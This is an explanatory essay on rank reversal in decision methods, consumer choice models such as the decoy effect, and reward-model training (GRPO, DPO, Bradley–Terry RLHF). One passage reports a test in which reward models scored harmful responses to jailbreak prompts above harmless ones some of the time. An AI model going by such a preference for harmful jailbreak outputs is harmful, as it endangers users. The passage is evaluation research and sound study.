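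Saaty and colleagues avoid this by taking the highest scores from the first menu only and letting later options score above 1. The original options then keep their order, but the result depends on which options came first. If the option that scores 12 had been on the first menu, A would have led B from the start. Peng and colleagues find a similar problem in a revised version of Belton and Gear's method. In their example, starting with A and adding B later puts B ahead by 67 to 63, but starting with B puts A ahead by 28 to 18. Kazibudzki cites a result by Jonathan Barzilai and Boaz Golany that no normalization method can prevent rank reversal.

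Multiplying the scores instead of adding them prevents rank reversal if the comparisons are consistent. Dividing by the totals then changes every option's product by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the order. B beats A by 81 to 72, with or without the copy. Saaty and colleagues object that multiplication gives the wrong answer when the criteria are measurements in the same unit, such as two costs in dollars, which people should add.

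Another solution is to grade each option against fixed standards, which Saaty calls absolute measurement. Schoner imagines an admissions committee that has ranked one day's applicants and receives more applications the next day. The new applications can change the order of the earlier ones if the committee uses relative comparisons, but not if it uses fixed standards. Since AHP allows both techniques, some students' admission could depend on which one the committee uses.

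### TOPSIS, PROMETHEE and ELECTRE

Other popular methods, such as TOPSIS, also depend on which options are included. TOPSIS builds two imaginary options, one from the best score on each criterion and one from the worst, and ranks the real options by how close they are to the first and how far from the second. A new option can move either reference point and also change the scale used to measure distance, which can reverse the ranks of existing options. *Resolving Rank Reversal in TOPSIS* (Shyur and Shih, 2024) analyzes how different ways of rescaling the scores contribute to these reversals.

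PROMETHEE compares the options in pairs on every criterion. An option's score is how strongly the criteria favor it over each of the others, on average, minus how strongly they favor the others over it. If every criterion has the same weight and records only which option is better, this is the Borda count with criteria in place of voters, so a third option can widen the gap between two others, as the padded answer did. In simulations, reversals tend to occur when the two options' scores are close.

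In ELECTRE, one option outranks another if the criteria that favor it have enough combined weight and no single criterion counts too strongly against it. These pairwise results can form a cycle, as majority votes can, and the steps that turn them into a ranking take all the options into account. Xiaoting Wang and Evangelos Triantaphyllou tested ELECTRE on ten published decision problems and found that replacing a losing option with a worse one changed the winner in six. José Figueira and Bernard Roy, who helped develop ELECTRE, replied that this shows the method's limits without invalidating it.

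### Scoring AI responses on several rubrics

Suppose a developer scores responses for helpfulness and safety. Response X scores 10 for helpfulness and 4 for safety, response Y scores 6 on both, and response Z scores 0 on both. The developer rescales each quality so that the lowest score in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds the two rescaled scores. X ranks first with 1.67, and Y ranks second with 1.60.

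The developer then samples a fourth response, W, which scores 20 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. This doubles the highest helpfulness score, which halves X's and Y's rescaled helpfulness scores and leaves their safety scores unchanged. Y now leads with 1.30, followed by X with 1.17 and W with 1.00. Because the lowest score on each quality is 0, this rescaling is the same as AHP's ideal mode, and W reverses the order of X and Y by raising the highest helpfulness score.

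X is 4 points more helpful than Y, and Y is 2 points safer than X. So X should win if a point of safety is worth less than 2 points of helpfulness, and Y should win if it is worth more. Each rescaling method sets this exchange rate differently, but adding W raises it above 2 under all three methods in the table below.

| What the developer divides each score by | Worth of a safety point in helpfulness points, without W | With W |
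|---|---|---|
| The group's total | 1.60 | 3.60 |
| The group's range | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| The group's standard deviation | 1.65 | 2.80 |

The third way is the most relevant to training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each a reward. It then subtracts the group's average from each reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely.

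With only one reward, this step can't change the order of two responses in the same group, because it subtracts the same number from both and divides both by the same positive number. This is also true if the developer adds several rewards together before normalizing. X then has a total reward of 14 and Y has 12, so X keeps the higher advantage whatever other responses are in the group.

The rest of the group still affects what the model learns from each response. In the group of X, Y and Z, the average reward is 8.7, so training makes X and Y more likely. If two responses like W replace Z, the average rises to 16.5 and training makes X and Y less likely.

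When raw rewards are added, the reward with the widest range tends to dominate. In the example, W has the highest sum, 20, despite scoring 0 for safety. Two extensions of GRPO, MO-GRPO (2025) and GDPO (2026), instead normalize each reward separately within the group before adding them. This keeps a reward from dominating just because its numbers are larger, but it makes the exchange rate between rewards depend on the group. When the group contains only X, Y and Z, X's advantage is 1.40 and Y's is 1.23. Adding W changes X's advantage to 0.71 and Y's to 0.94. Training would therefore push the policy more strongly toward X in the first group and toward Y in the second, although neither response's rewards have changed.

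A response that is at least as good as another on every reward and better on at least one always ranks above it under these methods, because they all give each reward a positive weight. Two responses can switch places only if each scores higher than the other on some reward, as often happens with helpfulness and safety. Reversals are more likely when the two are closely matched and the group contains an extreme response. The same is true of benchmarks that rescale models' scores on several tasks before averaging them.

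A developer can prevent these reversals by fixing the exchange rate in advance, for example by dividing each reward by its standard deviation over a large reference set of responses. X and Y would then keep the same order in every group. That order could still depend on which responses are in the reference set, but the developer can choose the set deliberately and report it. The developer could also decide directly how many points of helpfulness a point of safety is worth.

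## Do people's own choices change with the options on offer?

A voting rule or scoring formula can reverse the ranking of two options even if no judge's opinion of them changes. But judges may also choose differently when the options on offer change, and a better formula can't fix that by itself. Psychologists, economists and marketing researchers have studied such shifts for decades, mostly in choices among products.

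### The red bus and the blue bus

Luce's axiom holds that the ratio between two options' shares does not depend on which other options are offered. In 1960, a year after Luce published it, the economist Gerard Debreu objected with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music. Later writers replaced the recordings with buses, as *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

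Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that differs only in color. One would expect the car to keep its share and the blue bus to lose half its riders (Blavatskyy, 2023).

| Option | Share before | Share after, under Luce's axiom | Share after, in Debreu's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Blue bus | 50% | 33% | 25% |
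| Red bus | – | 33% | 25% |

Under Luce's axiom, the car and the blue bus must keep equal shares when the red bus is added, and the red bus must have the same share as the blue one. Adding a bus that differs only in its paint would therefore lead a third of the drivers to switch from their cars. Choosing different scores doesn't help. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer consider two buses and a train, each chosen half the time in any pair. The three scores must then be equal, so the train can't be the most popular of the three under a Luce model.

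In the similarity effect, a new option takes a more than proportional share of choices from the options most like it. Xu and colleagues' version of the red bus/blue bus example replaces the two buses with "cat" and "feline".

### A diverse population or a changeable person

This can happen even if every commuter keeps the same ranking throughout. Suppose 50 of 100 commuters rank the car first, 25 rank the options blue bus, red bus, car, and 25 rank them red bus, blue bus, car. When only the car and the blue bus are available, they split 50 to 50. When the red bus is added, the 25 who like it best switch to it. The odds of choosing the car over the blue bus rise from 1:1 to 2:1, so the population's choices violate Luce's axiom.

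Morgenbesser's diner, who switched pies on hearing about a third, is different, because no fixed ranking allows that switch.

Overall shares are often not enough to distinguish these cases. He and Natenzon (2023) apply the same model of random choice to both. In one application, the probabilities are market shares in a population of consumers with different but stable tastes. In the other, they describe one person whose choices vary because of mistakes or imperfect information.

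A developer whose annotators have stable but different tastes has to decide whose tastes the chatbot should serve. If each annotator's preference between two responses depends on which other responses are shown, the developer also has to decide which set of responses to rely on when measuring that preference.

### Nested logit and mixed logit

Economists have developed models that allow for the similarity effect. The nested logit sorts the options into groups of similar ones, called nests. Each nest *k* has a number λₖ, greater than 0 and at most 1, which is lower when its members are closer substitutes. If option *j* has score *s*ⱼ, let

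*N*ₖ = Σⱼ e^(*s*ⱼ/λₖ),

summing over the options in nest *k* that are on the menu. The probability of choosing option *i* from that nest is then

P(*i*) = [e^(*s*ᵢ/λₖ) / *N*ₖ] × [*N*ₖ^λₖ / Σₘ *N*ₘ^λₘ],

where the last sum runs over all the nests. The second bracket is the chance of choosing the nest, and the first is the chance of choosing *i* within it. If every λ is 1, this reduces to Luce's formula.

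If the two buses share one nest, the car is in another, and all three options have a score of 0, the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^λ), where λ is the bus nest's parameter. This share is 33% when λ is 1, 41% when λ is 0.5, and almost 50% when λ is close to 0.

The model also predicts that when the only two options come from the same nest, the log-odds between them are the difference in their scores divided by λ. With a λ of 0.5, a gap that would give odds of 3 to 2 between unrelated options gives odds of 9 to 4 between near-copies. Bakshi and colleagues explain that near-copies share most features, so small differences decide the choice and the better copy wins by more than its general popularity would suggest. They then looked for this pattern in votes on chatbot answers.

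The mixed logit represents differences in taste instead. Each person follows Luce's formula, but the scores depend on that person's tastes, θ. If *f*(θ) describes how common each set of tastes is, then the probability of choosing *i* from menu *Y* is

P(*i* | *Y*) = ∫ [e^(*s*ᵢ(θ)) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ⱼ(θ))] *f*(θ) dθ,

where the sum covers the options in *Y*. Suppose half of the commuters give the car a score of 5 and any bus 0, while the other half give any bus 5 and the car 0. The car and the blue bus then get 50% each. After the red bus arrives, the car keeps 49.5% and each bus gets about 25%.

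To use a nested logit, a researcher has to decide which options belong together, which is easy for buses but harder for paraphrases. A mixed logit instead needs a description of how tastes vary across the population. Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model. In a random utility model, each option's value to the chooser is partly random but doesn't depend on which other options are offered, and the chooser always takes the option with the highest value.

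### Regularity

Every random utility model has a property called regularity, which means that adding options to a menu cannot raise the share of an option already on it. If *Z* is a smaller menu inside *Y*, then for every option *x* in *Z*,

P(*x* | *Z*) ≥ P(*x* | *Y*).

To see why, suppose we draw one value for every option, which ranks them all. In every draw where *x* comes first on the larger menu, it also comes first on the smaller one, because its value is the same and the smaller menu only removes some of its rivals. This is true however the values vary, even if those of similar options move closely together.

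Adding the red bus violates Luce's axiom but not regularity, since the car's share stays the same and the blue bus's share falls. Differences in taste can't explain a violation of regularity, where adding one option raises another's share. Some people must have switched to an existing option because of a new one they didn't choose.

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, repeat an example of a diner who never orders the most expensive dish. Adding an even more expensive dish can lead this diner to order the one they had been avoiding. No fixed ranking of the dishes produces this switch, whether or not it is reasonable. As late as 1977, though, Luce wrote that regularity, the rule that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen, was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not contradicted.

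### The attraction effect

Huber, Payne and Puto found violations that didn't depend on special rules like the diner's. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets, and described each option with two numbers. In one problem, a six-pack of beer costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while another costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70. The researchers could then add a third six-pack that costs $1.80 and has a rating of 40.

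The third beer is a decoy. The first beer (the target) dominates it, meaning that the target is at least as good on both attributes and better on one. The more expensive beer (the competitor) doesn't dominate the decoy, because the decoy is cheaper.

Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, even though students chose the decoys only about 2% of the time. The target gained in 18 of 24 comparisons, and one car's share rose from 44% to 66%. This attraction effect violates regularity, the condition that adding an option never raises the share of an existing one. No Bradley–Terry model, nested logit or mixed logit with fixed tastes can reproduce it.

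These figures compare different groups of students. To see whether individuals changed their choices, Huber and colleagues asked 93 of the students to choose again two weeks later, without the decoys. Students switched between target and competitor 109 times, choosing the target only with the decoy present in 69 cases and only with it absent in 40. If they had just been inconsistent, they would have switched about equally in both directions. But the overall effect was small, perhaps because some students repeated their earlier answers. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it.

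The decoy may work by changing how large a difference looks. In the beer example, it widens the range of quality ratings from 20 points to 30, which may make the competitor's 20-point lead seem smaller. Rescaling rewards by the group's range similarly shrinks a fixed difference when the range widens. But a decoy rated 30 widened the range further, and across the products, such extreme decoys and moderate ones both raised the target's share by about 13 points.

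Another possibility is that people compare the options in pairs and choose the one with the most wins, as in a Borda count. The target always beats the decoy, but the competitor may not.

### The compromise effect

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who are unsure of their preferences choose the option they can most easily justify. One justification is that the option is clearly better than something else on offer, and another is that it's a compromise between two extremes.

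Simonson told some of 372 students that their classmates would evaluate their choices and promised the others confidentiality. The attraction effect was about 17 percentage points stronger among students who expected an evaluation. That could matter for annotators who have to explain their choices to a supervisor.

Options also gained an average of 17.5 points in share when they were in the middle, a pattern called the compromise effect. Nine of the 11 differences were statistically significant. In one case, students compared a $350 television with a $299 one that had a slightly worse picture. When the third option was a better television for $503, 51% chose the $350 set and 23% chose the $299 one. When the third option was a much worse television for $146, the ranking reversed, with 43% choosing the $350 set and 48% choosing the $299 one.

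Fixed rankings could have produced this reversal, so it doesn't prove that anyone's preferences depended on the menu. But those rankings would have to be rather odd. By regularity, at least 51% of the students would have chosen the $350 set from the original pair, and at least 48% would have chosen the $299 set. Adding the $503 set would then have taken about 25 points from the $299 set and almost none from the $350 set. For that to happen, about a quarter of the students would have had to like the most expensive television best and the middle-priced one least.

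The results for calculator batteries are harder to explain with fixed rankings. Students always chose between the same two batteries, but Simonson sometimes described a third that they couldn't have. When this made the 12-hour battery the middle option, 66% chose it, compared with 40% when it wasn't. A random utility model predicts the same share in both cases, because the available options were the same.

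| Finding | Luce's formula | Nested logit | Mixed logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A near-copy takes most of its share from its twin | Cannot represent it | Can, if the twins share a nest | Can |
| A different third option puts another option in the middle and raises its share | Cannot | Can sometimes, by grouping unlike options | Can sometimes, with unusual tastes |
| A decoy raises the target's share | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot |
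| An unavailable option changes the shares | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot |

A model can represent the last two findings only if an option's score depends on the other options on offer. Simonson did this by adding terms to a logit model. Among students promised confidentiality, dominating another option added 1.17 to an option's score, multiplying its odds against an otherwise equal rival by about 3.2. Being in the middle added 0.63, multiplying the odds by about 1.9. These models describe the choices better, but they don't give each option a single score.

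### The replication dispute

Most early demonstrations of the attraction effect described products with numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 38 studies to test whether it persists in more realistic choices. The effect was significant in four of five tests that used only numbers, and in two of five that combined numbers with pictures or verbal descriptions. It was not significant in any of 27 other tests in which people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number.

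Some of the experiments changed only how the options were presented. In one, a decoy raised the share of people choosing a risky gamble from 14% to 28% when they read the chance of winning as a percentage, but only from 24% to 26% when a shaded wheel showed it. In another, a decoy television raised the share choosing the television it was meant to favor from 33% to 57% when a number gave the picture quality. When people judged quality from photographs, the decoy lowered that share from 53% to 35%, though a much larger repeat found no effect in either direction.

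Frederick and colleagues call such a fall a repulsion effect. For example, fewer people chose grape Kool-Aid after they had also tasted a watered-down version. Only one of these falls was clearly significant. In that case, 70% of people chose Volvic water over a rival brand, but only 52% did when the menu also included "Duck Fart Spring Water". A bad option may make people think less of similar options.

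Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the attraction effect and found it reliably in only 11 cases. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions each made the effect substantially smaller.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year that many of these failures were predictable. A decoy should have little influence if people already have a strong preference between the main options, don't notice that the target is better than the decoy, or especially like or dislike the decoy. Differences in how much people care about each attribute can also hide the effect. This is a reasonable defense of the original experiments, but it means their results apply to fewer choices. As Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) point out, research on the effect had studied only people who were close to indifferent between the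 options.

In *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*, Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020) designed a test with movies that met the conditions in the reply, and still found no attraction effect.

Later experiments suggest that the attraction effect doesn't depend on numerals. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, showed people photographs of a large, expensive bottle of olive oil and a small, cheap one. Adding a large bottle that was only partly full raised the full large bottle's share of choices from 42.5% to 69.9%. Adding a partly full small bottle raised the full small bottle's share from 57.5% to 80.1%. But when the options differed in qualities such as color or shape, which have no natural scale, decoys reduced the share of the option they were meant to favor.

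Brendl and colleagues conclude that the attraction effect is more likely when people can perceive an attribute as a magnitude. This explains why photographs of oil levels can produce it while flavors of jelly beans don't. It doesn't explain every case, since the movie experiment and others with pictures have given different results. Rath and Marupudi (2025), in *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect*, still describe the effect as robust for numerical stimuli but inconsistent for perceptual ones.

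### Could a decoy influence people who judge prose?

The padded answer resembles a decoy because it's worse than the balanced answer but not clearly worse than the direct one. If the attraction effect applied, some annotators who had preferred the direct answer would switch to the balanced one. A repulsion effect would lead others to switch from the balanced answer to the direct one. Either effect would be in addition to the reversal under the Borda count, which happens even if no annotator changes their mind.

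The closest evidence suggests that any attraction effect on choices between pieces of prose would be weak. Frederick and colleagues repeated an experiment by Sankar Sen that described restaurants in a few words, such as "superb taste, hearty portions". Sen had reported that a decoy raised the target's share from 38% to 61%. In the repeat, with about 200 people, the share went from 47% to 49%, which could easily be chance. The decoy also didn't raise the target's share when they presented orange juice with a price and a verbal description of quality.

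Still, choosing a restaurant from a short description is different from reading several full answers to a question. Some features of an answer, such as its length or the number of sources it cites, are also easy to see as quantities. An annotator who cares about brevity could treat a long response much as a shopper would treat a partly full bottle.

Asking for numerical ratings might also bring back the decoy effect. When Frederick and colleagues had people rate each television's picture before choosing, a decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41%. But similar requests did not bring the effect back in their experiments with gambles and orange juice. A developer who asks annotators to score every response before picking a favorite should check whether scoring changes their choices.

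When annotators see only two responses at a time, no third response is displayed as a decoy, though they may remember earlier ones. Similarity can still affect their judgments, because they may choose between two near-copies more decisively than those responses' records against others would predict.

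## How can an extra response reverse what a reward model learns?

A third response in the training data can make a reward model rank two others against the majority's preference, even if every annotator judges all three consistently. This happens most easily when annotators pick a favorite from three or more responses at once. Showing responses in pairs prevents that kind of reversal, but not the one in the padded-answer example, which comes from how the Bradley–Terry model combines results from different pairs.

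### Picking a favorite from a longer menu

Xu and colleagues imagine a population in which 60% of people like one kind of answer and 40% like another. Everyone chooses from the same three answers, two equivalent ones of the majority's kind and one of the minority's kind. The majority splits evenly between its two answers, so each gets 30% of the choices, while the minority's answer gets 40%.

Training then fits the reward model's scores to these shares. Under the extended Bradley–Terry formula, the odds of choosing one answer over another equal e raised to the difference in their scores. The odds of choosing the minority's answer over either of the others are 0.4 to 0.3, so its score is higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If the menu had only one answer of each kind, the shares would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the majority's answer would score higher by ln(3/2), or about 0.41.

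The majority has split its vote, as in Tideman's class election. As with the red and blue buses, the formula can't represent that answers share supporters, so it can account for a 30% share only by giving the answer a low score.

In practice the menu varies, because a language model samples the responses. Let ζ be the probability that the original model produces an answer of the majority's kind, and let *k* be the number of responses on each menu. Xu and colleagues assume that people are indifferent between answers of the same kind and that the reward model gives each kind a single score. They prove that, with enough data, training favors the minority's kind if the majority's share of the population is below

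F(ζ) = (ζ − ζ^*k*) / (1 − ζ^*k* − (1 − ζ)^*k*).

F(ζ) is the average share of the menu that the majority's kind takes up, counting only menus that contain both kinds. If both kinds had the same score, the model would predict that annotators choose the majority's kind this often. When they choose it less often, training lowers that kind's score.

Suppose the original model produces the majority's kind of response 80% of the time and each menu has four responses. Then F is (0.8 − 0.4096) / (1 − 0.4096 − 0.0016), or about 0.66, so a majority of 60% loses. The threshold F rises with the size of the menu.

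| Responses on each menu | Majority needed for its kind to score higher |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 6 | 73% |
| 10 | 78% |

With pairs, the threshold is 50% whatever the original model produces. With longer menus, it is also 50% if the original model produces both kinds equally often. Problems arise when the original model already tends to produce the kind of answer most people like, because the menu then contains more of those answers and they split the same votes.

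In simulations with these numbers, language models trained on enough pairs consistently produced the kind of response the majority preferred, while those trained on larger menus consistently produced the kind the minority preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model, failed in the same way.

The failure is so complete partly because Xu and colleagues make the weight on reward grow with the amount of data in the last step of training. The penalty for moving away from the original model stays fixed, so it eventually stops mattering. If the two had equal, fixed weights, a score gap of ln(4/3) would still shift the model in the wrong direction, but it would raise the minority's kind of answer only from 20% of the model's answers to 25%.

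### The Oppenheimer experiment

Xu and colleagues also produced the reversal with real text. They collected answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, while GPT-4 tended to add information about who Oppenheimer was.

The researchers also used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. They asked it to pick its favorite response from each menu, telling it 70% of the time to imagine wanting to learn more and 30% of the time to imagine wanting a concise answer. The simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether the menu had two responses or four.

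The researchers trained one reward model on 800 pairs, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. They trained another on 800 menus, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, then tested both on new pairs. The first model picked the simulated annotators' favorite about 70% of the time and almost always scored the GPT-4 answer higher. The second picked the favorite less than half the time, worse than guessing, and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher.

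The formula predicts this result. GPT-4's answers made up 75% of each longer menu but were chosen only 70% of the time, or about 23% for each answer, compared with 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer. By the same reasoning, a menu with two answers from each model would not have caused a reversal, so the cause is the uneven mix rather than the number of responses. The published experiment used one prompt and no human annotators, although Xu and colleagues say other prompts gave similar results. It shows that the mechanism works on a real reward model, but it doesn't measure how often the mechanism distorts real training data.

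Such data exists outside the laboratory. Some companies have a model suggest several replies to a worker helping a customer, and use the worker's pick as training feedback.

A developer might split each pick into pairs, counting the chosen response as the winner over each of the others. Xu and colleagues suggest that this could be more robust but warn that it may have other flaws. In their three-answer example, the odds are still 4 to 3, because the minority's answer beats a given majority answer on 40% of the menus and loses to it on 30%. Asking for a full ranking, or showing each pair separately, would help, because 60% of people would then put each of the majority's answers above the minority's.

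### When a response's probability is also its score

Even with separate pairs, an extra response can reverse what some training methods learn. Inclusive learning, for example, aims to produce a language model whose answers reflect the range of preferences in a population, so a 60–40 split in preferences should lead to a 60–40 mix of answers. Rather than training a separate reward model, it scores each response by the logarithm of the language model's probability of giving it.

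Suppose annotators compare one answer of each kind, and 60% choose the majority's. To match their choices, the language model must make each answer of the majority's kind 1.5 times as probable as each answer of the minority's kind. But that ratio applies to individual answers. If there are 10 possible answers of the majority's kind and *N* of the minority's, the total probabilities of the two kinds are in the ratio 15 to *N*, so

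P(majority's kind) = 15 / (15 + *N*).

When *N* is 10, the model gives the majority's kind of answer 60% of the time, as intended. That share falls to 13% when *N* is 100 and 1.5% when *N* is 1,000. Nobody's preferences have changed, and the extra answers don't have to appear in the training data. This calculation leaves out the penalty for moving away from the original model, but Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the share still approaches zero as *N* grows.

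They expect this to favor long answers. An idea that takes a thousand words to express has far more paraphrases than one that takes ten, so the long idea would tend to win even if most people preferred the short one. Sequence likelihood calibration, another method that treats probabilities as scores, has the same flaw.

Standard RLHF avoids this particular problem because it multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that depends on its score. If a thousand paraphrases together start with 40% of the original model's probability, they get no further advantage from being numerous.

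### From pairs to the Borda count

Standard RLHF on pairs can still reverse two responses, and the reason lies in the equation that the fitted scores satisfy. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the share of annotators who prefer *a* to *b*, and let σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), so that the Bradley–Terry model predicts a share of σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)). If every pair appears equally often in the data, training minimizes

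*L* = −Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) ln σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)),

where the sum covers every pair in both orders. At the minimum, the derivative of *L* with respect to each score is zero. For response *a*, this means that

Σ σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*c*)) = Σ *p*(*a*, *c*),

where both sums run over every other response *c*. The left side adds up the shares that the model predicts for *a*, and the right side adds up the shares that *a* actually won. Dividing both sides by the number of other responses shows that the model reproduces each response's average win rate. It need not reproduce the result of any single pair.

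Now suppose that *a* has a higher score than *b*. The model then predicts that *a* beats *b* head to head and does better than *b* against every third response. So *a* has the higher predicted average win rate, and since predicted and actual averages are equal, it has the higher actual average too. The scores therefore rank responses by average win rate, which gives the same order as the Borda count because that count adds up the same wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this result in *Distributional Preference Learning* and show that it still holds when training penalizes large scores.

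In the padded-answer example, the balanced answer gets 40% of the votes against the direct answer and 100% against the padded one, for an average win rate of 0.70. The direct answer gets 60% against each of the others, so its average is 0.60. The padded answer gets 0% against the balanced answer and 40% against the direct one, so its average is 0.20. These averages are the Borda totals of 7, 6 and 2, divided by 10.

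Solving the equations gives the balanced answer a score 0.31 above the direct answer's, and the padded answer a score 1.24 below the direct answer's. Without the padded answer, the direct answer would score 0.41 above the balanced one.

| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced and direct | 40% | 58% |
| Balanced and padded | 100% | 82% |
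| Direct and padded | 60% | 78% |

No set of scores, with one score per response, can match all three results. The balanced answer's unanimous win over the padded one requires a wide gap between their scores, while the direct answer's narrower win over the padded one requires a small gap. Those two gaps would put the balanced answer above the direct one, but most annotators prefer the direct one. Training produces a compromise that gets every pair's win rate somewhat wrong and ranks the balanced answer above the direct one.

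Procaccia and colleagues show that the scores depend only on the average win rates. Suppose that in a second group of annotators, 60% prefer the balanced answer to the direct one, and 80% prefer each of those answers to the padded one. The average win rates are again 0.70, 0.60 and 0.20, so training gives exactly the same reward model, even though most people in this group, unlike most in the first, do not want the chatbot to take a side.

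Siththaranjan and colleagues show that training in effect orders responses by their average percentile in the annotators' rankings of the available responses. This is why an extra response can widen the gap between two others.

These results don't require disagreement between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a judgment but that the reward model isn't given "hidden context", such as who the annotator is or which criterion they are applying. They tested this on a public Anthropic dataset that combines comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness.

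Researchers gave reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness data scored the harmful response higher 4% of the time, compared with 52% for a model trained only on helpfulness data and 25% for one trained on both. The researchers then trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each response. Ranking responses by the low end of that range reduced the figure from 25% to 13%, with little loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. The experiment shows the effect of mixing two criteria, not of adding a response, because the set of responses stayed the same.

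### How common the extra response has to be

Developers rarely collect the same number of comparisons for every pair of responses. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) adapt the Borda result to responses that appear with different frequencies. Each response is then ranked by the probability that a random annotator prefers it to one drawn at random from the training data, so comparisons with common responses carry more weight than comparisons with rare ones. They prove this for DPO, where the ratio of the trained model's probability for a response to the original model's replaces the reward score.

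In the example with five annotators, suppose the direct and balanced answers are equally common in the data. The balanced answer then scores higher than the direct one if padded answers make up more than 20% of the sampled responses, and lower if they make up less. A language model that often pads its answers could easily exceed 20%.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with a much lower threshold. Half of the population values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half at 3, 9 and 4. Training ranks the second response above the first when the third makes up 2% of the sample, but reverses that order when it makes up 4%. Such a small change is enough because the first two responses are almost tied head to head, at 50.2% to 49.8%. The average values are 4.5 for the first and 5 for the second, so a developer who wanted to maximize average value would choose the second in both cases.

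The dependence remains even with unlimited comparisons collected in the same proportions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average values from anonymous comparisons, because they don't contain enough information.

Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four answers as the options and estimated how Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each one. When all four were equally likely to be sampled, the Borda method ranked the third answer first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability among the answers put a different one first. Survey answers only roughly resemble chatbot responses, and the comparisons come from a statistical model, but the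 groups' opinions did differ.

### When the other responses stop mattering

The order of two responses can reverse only if the one that loses head to head does better than the winner against some third response, as the balanced answer does against the padded one. If one response beats another and does at least as well against everything else, it has the higher average win rate no matter which responses are on the menu or how often each appears.

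If the annotators form a single Bradley–Terry population, they all share the same underlying scores and depart from them only through random error of the kind the formula describes. As Procaccia and colleagues explain, training then recovers the true scores as the number of comparisons of each pair grows without limit, so adding or removing a response doesn't change the scores of the others. With limited data, an extra response can still shift the others' scores by chance, but this error shrinks as the developer collects more comparisons.

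Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a weaker condition, the scores still rank responses by their average value. Each annotator's opinion of a response may differ from the population's average opinion, but these differences must be independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response.

Near-copies violate this condition. Someone who likes the balanced answer more than most people do will probably also like the padded answer more than most, so the differences aren't independent. A single Bradley–Terry population is a reasonable approximation when annotators are all trying to judge the same thing, such as which of two summaries has fewer errors, but a poor one when people hold opposing views on the question. Shirali and colleagues prove that a population may not fit the Bradley–Terry model even if each group within it does.

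### How training can overturn a unanimous preference

The Borda result assumes that training can set each response's score independently. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, repeats Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig's warning that voting theory deals with separate candidates, whereas a language model's outputs form a vast, structured space. A reward model has to score responses no annotator has seen, so it computes each score from features of the text. Raising one response's score therefore changes the scores of similar responses.

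Under the Borda count, a response that everyone ranks above another always scores higher, because it gets more points from every annotator. But Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward model can reverse even a unanimous preference if its scores are weighted sums of features. Many reward models compute their final score as such a sum, using features from a language model.

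Their proof uses three responses and a near-copy of each, and the table below illustrates it with numbers chosen to fit it. The reward model uses only two features, length and accuracy, both measured relative to response C. Sixty percent of annotators value a response at its length plus three times its accuracy. The other 40% care only about brevity, so they value a response at minus its length. Each annotator ranks the responses by these values without error.

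| Response | Length | Accuracy | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| A, trimmed | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| B, trimmed | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, revised | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

The revised version of C is slightly shorter and slightly more accurate, and every annotator prefers it. But a Bradley–Terry model fit to all the pairs gives length a weight of about 0.22 and accuracy a weight of about 0.09, so the revised version gets a lower reward than the original. It would get a higher reward only if the weight on accuracy were more than twice the weight on length.

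The other responses cause the reversal. If the developer compared only C and its revision, training would rank the revision higher. The comparisons among A, B and C involve much larger differences, and annotators disagree about all of them, so those comparisons largely determine the two weights. The revision differs so little from C that ranking the two wrongly adds almost nothing to the training loss.

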